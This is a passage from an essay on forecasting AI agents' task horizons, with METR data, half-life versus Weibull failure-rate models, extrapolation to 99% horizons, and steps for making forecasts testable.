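| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 min | 20 min | 26 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 63 min | 280 min | 0.07 |

The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates. A later correction cut the model's 50% horizon to 12 hours, which raises the ratio to about 0.09. The figures reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, 12 hours and 70 minutes, give a ratio of 0.10.

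The result for any one model is inconclusive. METR's 95% range for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44. But all the ratios are lower than predicted, and they have fallen as models improved, when they should have stayed the same. The models attempted many of the same tasks, though, so these results aren't independent.

METR reads both horizons off the fitted curve from the first section, on which their ratio is 4^(−1/b). Exponential decay is steeper at every task length than a curve with b = 1, which has a ratio of 0.25. If agents had half-lives, METR's method should therefore give ratios somewhat above 0.25, but not necessarily 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are at 0.25, and the other three models in the table are below it.

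METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks are stronger evidence. If GPT-5 had a half-life of 137 minutes, six attempts at a task of about that length would all succeed or all fail about 3% of the time, like six coin tosses landing the same way. For tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the chance is at most 7%. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of them. Across all of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if only task length and the system's ability mattered.

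Human success rates fit a half-life model even less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours under his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.) The difference may arise because people are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes. The figures also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

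### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the agent has a half-life. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A curve with an extra constant always fits better, so Ord gave little weight to the fit. He concluded from the consistency of the estimates that agents that survive the early part of a task become less likely to fail.

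Ord had mentioned another explanation in a footnote to his first essay. A lump of mixed isotopes loses its short-lived atoms first, so its overall decay rate falls even though no atom's rate changes. Tasks of the same length could likewise have different half-lives. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 50% on five-hour tasks and 49% on six-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to about 2% in the sixth, even though it is constant within every task. The ratio of the agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is 0.15, slightly lower than GPT-5's.

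Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve cannot distinguish between these explanations. When b is 1 or less (a ratio of 0.25 or less), some mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate.

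Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice in a row should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate falls during a task, the two short attempts are less likely to both succeed, because each includes the early period when the failure rate is highest.

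None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found a falling rate, though this doesn't rule one out, and some found a rising rate. When Zhao compared attempts from separate batches of runs, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. This result is fragile, because when Zhao compared all attempts but kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, it held for three of five leading models in the older data and none of ten in the newer.

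Even the rising rates depend on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on a chain of simple calculations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to 48 steps. A second small model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were artificial exercises, but if METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, that extra difficulty could be mistaken for a failure rate that rises during a task.

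The simplest half-life model, in which task length alone determines the risk, has therefore failed. Each task may still have its own constant rate. Zhao recommends that evaluators find out more by recording whether an agent is still on track at checkpoints fixed in advance, which takes little effort.

### What the choice of curve does to a date

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. The next table extends three curves to GPT-5's 99% horizon. The half-life curve matches only its 50% horizon, while the other two also match its 80% horizon. The last column shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if it doubled every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reports for the newest systems.

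| Curve | GPT-5's 99% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2 minutes | 22 months |
| METR's curve | 29 seconds | 29 months |
| Weibull | 14 seconds | 33 months |

Nobody has measured which row is right. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". His own comparison produced a numerical forecast, which made it possible to tell that it was probably too optimistic about reliable work.

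### Five steps

Ord's comparison could fail because he specified what most people leave vague. Here is the same treatment for "AI is hitting a wall", with figures chosen as an illustration:

1. Name the quantity. It could be the longest 50% horizon on the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, which now stands at about 40 hours.
2. Write the curve. The horizon rises a little further, then stays below 80 hours until at least November 2027.
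3. State the mechanism. Developers have run out of checkable problems for reinforcement learning, and no other method makes up for it.
4. Say what would refute it. A model whose horizon is above 80 hours even at the bottom of its error range would do so. If the tasks are too short to measure 80 hours, the test can't be run, and it is better to find that out beforehand.
5. Compare it with a plain trend line on data not used in the fit. By November 2027, the horizon would be about 145 hours at METR's long-run pace and about 400 at the recent one.

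People skip the last step most often. Nguyen and Fithian provide a good example of it. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results with a curve fitted to the other four. Keeping each family within one group prevented a curve from scoring well on a task merely because it had been fitted to a near-copy.

A forecaster interested in dates should hold back the most recent models instead, or wait for new ones. Because Cotra had published a median and a range, she could tell within two months that her forecast for 2026 was probably too low. Data from another setting provide a harder test. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's.

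When a comparison fails, its supporters can usually repair it. Letting each task have its own half-life saves Ord's idea, but freely chosen half-lives can fit many curves, so fitting METR's is no longer strong evidence for the idea. The repaired version has to predict something else, such as the rule about two short attempts and one long one.

### In defence of loose images

These steps would have excluded some of the most important ideas about AI. When I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965, he had no measure of AI's research ability and no growth curve. Jones published his research equation thirty years later, and METR estimated the speed-up in 2026. Anyone who dismissed Good for lacking a testable model would have missed a possibility that no model then included.

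Hesse's account supports this defence. The neutral part of an analogy is useful because nobody has tested it yet, and scientists who discarded every untested likeness would lose a source of new hypotheses. Insisting on measurement can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. Ord could test his half-life because METR's tasks end in a clear success or failure. A comparison about judgment or trust may matter more, but it would be much harder to test.

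Precision doesn't always improve a forecast. Von Foerster's population equation had a named quantity, a curve, a mechanism and a margin of error, but the date it predicted was still wrong, and Good's vaguer argument has held up better.

But it has aged better partly because it committed him to so little. His argument was a reason to watch and prepare for AI that speeds up AI research, but it couldn't support a date. People can prepare for a possibility without one, just as they install smoke alarms without predicting when a fire will start. Similarly, the image of AI progress hitting a wall is a good reason to check whether developers are running short of data or money, but someone who says that progress will stop in 2027 needs to have done that check first.
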